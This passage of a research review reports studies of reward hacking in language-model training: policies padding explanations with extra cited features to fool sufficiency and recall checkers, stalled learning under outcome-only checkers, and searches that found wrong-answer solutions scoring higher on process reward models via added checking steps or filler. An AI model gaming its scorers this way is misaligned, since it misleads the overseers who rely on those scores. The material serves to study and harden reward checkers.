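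| Noise, 30% per feature | 35.1% | −0.117 | 0.641 |
| One rule missing | 6.6% | −0.083 | 0.875 and 0.840 |
| Cannot tell related features apart | 3.6% | +0.020 | 0.844 and 0.806 |
| Language model picks out the features | 9.0% | −0.067 | 0.865 |

Where the table gives two rewards, they come from runs with different random seeds.

### Which faults led to which failures

The sufficiency and recall checkers led to padding. With the sufficiency checker, the number of features cited per explanation rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. In the first run, the checker rated the final explanations at 0.940 when their true reward was 0.667. A length penalty would have missed this padding because the explanations got shorter as the policy packed more features into fewer words. They fell from 65 words to 57 in one run and from 68 to 58 in the other.

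Training with the outcome-only checker stalled instead. Nearly every explanation stated the right decision, so whole groups earned the same reward, and 137 of the 150 training steps had no effect. This is a harsher test of outcome rewards than mathematics would be, because the model is told the decision at the start. In mathematics, the model has to work out the answer, and learning to do so can improve its reasoning.

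Noise caused a more diffuse decline. At 5% per feature it did little harm, but at 15% and 30% the policy ended up worse than it had started. One late explanation cited two different access rules and contradicted itself about the decision. Training settings also mattered. In an early version without a limit on the size of each update, the true reward with 15% noise fell to 0.083, though the researchers measured this on only eight cases.

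The remaining faults did little damage. A checker with a missing rule gives many explanations the wrong score but mostly ranks them in the right order, and GRPO-style training depends mainly on the ranking.

### How well the audit predicted the damage

On these runs, the audit separated harmful checkers from fairly harmless ones. Every checker that ranked the worse explanation above the better one less than 10% of the time produced a policy better than the starting model, and all the others produced a worse one. The researchers expected the policy to exploit the language-model checker, because at the start of training it rated explanations at 0.884 on average when the true figure was 0.731. But the audit found few errors in its rankings, and the single run with it ended at 0.865, about as good as training with the exact checker.

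The direction of the misrating helped predict the type of failure. Padding appeared with checkers that rated explanations too high, and the diffuse decline appeared with noisy checkers that rated them too low. But the outcome-only checker also rated explanations too high, and it led to stalled learning instead of padding. Predicting stalled learning requires a short trial run to measure how often whole groups receive the same reward.

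Arunkumar and colleagues summarise the damage, meaning the true reward lost compared with the exact checker, in a formula:

damage ≈ β × s × u

Here s is how often the checker prefers the worse explanation, and u is the share of training steps that change the policy. The factor β was 1.81 for checkers that rate too high and 0.77 for those that rate too low. The researchers conclude that overrating is more dangerous than underrating, and advise developers who must choose to prefer a checker that rates too low.

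The table supports this conclusion less than the two factors suggest. The recall checker and the checker with 15% noise preferred the worse explanation about equally often and did similar damage, 0.18 for the recall checker and 0.19 and 0.22 for the noisy one. The overrating checker looks more than twice as harmful only after the formula adjusts for the half of its training steps that had no effect.

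The researchers fitted the formula after the runs had finished, so the real test was a second set of runs with different software. The same type of failure appeared, but the losses were much smaller. In the first new run, the formula predicted a loss of 0.311 with the sufficiency checker, and the actual loss was 0.084. With the outcome-only checker, it predicted 0.389, and the actual loss was 0.033. The sufficiency checker lowered the true reward in all ten replication runs, but in three of them the loss was too small to distinguish from chance. Changing the number of trained parameters, the numerical precision and the length of the preliminary training did not explain why the original losses were so much larger.

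The new runs give better support for the warning about overrating. With the same settings and seed, the drop was 0.122 with the recall checker and 0.083 with the sufficiency checker, but only 0.018 with 15% noise. A developer can therefore use this kind of audit to help choose between checkers, but not yet to predict how large a drop a given fault will cause.

The team also tested the trained models on access rules from real public software. The model trained on the sufficiency checker had the highest overall score of the six versions tested, 0.779, because most features matter in these rules and it cited nearly all of them. Its recall was 0.965, but its precision was only 0.702. A developer who looked at the overall score alone would have picked its padded explanations as the best.

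These results cover short explanations of access decisions by models with about 4 billion parameters. Several checkers had only one run in the original set. Repeating the audit in mathematics would require a reliable measure of the true quality of reasoning, which developers lack when they turn to a process reward model.

### Searching for many different exploits

An ordinary search for weaknesses tends to return many versions of the same exploit. In the preprint *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, Shihab and Afrin (2026), who also worked on *EST-PRM*, tried to find a wider range of exploits. They sorted possible edits into a grid of 25 cells, with five kinds of edit in five sizes, and kept the most successful edit in each cell. The kinds included a confident wrong conclusion, added checking steps and a wrong answer repeated several times.

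The search began with correct solutions to GSM8K problems. Each edit made the final answer wrong and counted as an exploit if the score still rose. The researchers used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B to score 45 edits to each of 107 solutions, then ran the same test on 82 solutions to harder problems from MATH-500.

| Problems | Way of combining step scores | Exploits found | Largest rise in score |
|---|---|---|---|
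| GSM8K | Average | 44 | 0.294 |
| GSM8K | Lowest | 1 | not given |
| MATH-500 | Average | 41 | 0.232 |
| MATH-500 | Lowest | 19 | 0.020 |

Padding explains why averaging the step scores and taking the lowest one gave different results. The successful edits mostly added fluent checking steps after the wrong answer, which raised the average but could not raise the lowest score. In a control test, meaningless filler worked too, so the added text did not have to be persuasive. On MATH-500, the lowest-score rule still allowed exploits but kept them very small.

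The number of exploits can therefore be misleading, because many raise the score only slightly. A scorer from the open project RLHFlow had 645 exploits when its step scores were averaged and 675 when the lowest step score was used, but the largest increase in the average was only 0.005. Even for the Qwen scorer, many exploits were minor. On GSM8K, its score rose for 16.8% of the problems, but by more than 0.1 for only 3.7%.

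All of these exploits end in wrong answers, so they would earn no outcome reward, and gating would also withhold their process reward. The test does not cover flawed positives, which pass the answer check. A low count of exploits under the lowest-score rule also does not show that the rule is safe for training, because the policy that learned to write a single opening line exploited the same scorer under that rule.

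Shihab and Afrin then trained the Qwen scorer to give lower scores to the exploits they had found, and searched again on other problems. The share of problems with an exploit fell from 14.8% to between 3.7% and 7.4%, depending on the run. The largest score increase from an exploit fell from 0.333 to about 0.2. The wide-ranging search did not improve the repair, because training on randomly chosen exploits worked at least as well. The retrained scorer also gave higher scores to both correct and corrupted solutions. They tested only one round of repair, whereas a scorer that trains alongside a policy, as in PRIME, changes continually.

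### What an audit can certify

Shihab and Afrin prove that a developer can search 96% of the cells in such a grid, repair every weakness found, and still leave a severe one, because the most serious weakness may lie in a cell that the search missed. They illustrate this with a simulated grid of 576 cells in which they knew the severity of every weakness and set the highest severity to 1.

| Share of cells repaired | Worst remaining weakness |
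|---|---|
| 29% | 1.00 |
| 55% | 0.95 |
| 82% | 0.95 |
| 96% | 0.62 |
| 99.8% | 0.15 |

Raising the share of repaired cells from 55% to 82% did not improve the worst case. Coverage does limit the average weakness. If 96% of cells have a weakness of at most 0.017 and the rest at most 0.62, the average cannot exceed about 0.04. But training moves a policy toward whatever raises its reward most, so a low average offers little protection if the policy can reach one severe weakness.

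To limit the worst case, an audit also has to show that no possible exploit is very different from the ones it tested. Shihab and Afrin prove that, under standard conditions,

worst remaining rise in score ≤ ε + L × r

where ε is the largest rise left among the tested exploits, r is the greatest distance from any possible exploit to the nearest tested one, and L limits how fast the rise can change with distance. When they put estimates from the Qwen scorer into the formula, testing 20 of the 25 cells gave a limit of 0.02 + 0.46 × 1 = 0.48. That is higher than the largest rise found before any repair, so it certifies nothing useful. The limit dropped to 0.02 only when the audit covered every cell.

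Shihab and Afrin do not present even the 0.02 as a guarantee. Their value for L is only the largest one they observed, and 25 cells cannot represent everything a policy might write. Failing to find an exploit in a cell also does not prove that the cell has none. In their test of a Skywork scorer, for example, the search found no exploits because the software could not read the scorer's output and returned zero for every solution. They excluded the run instead of counting the scorer as robust.
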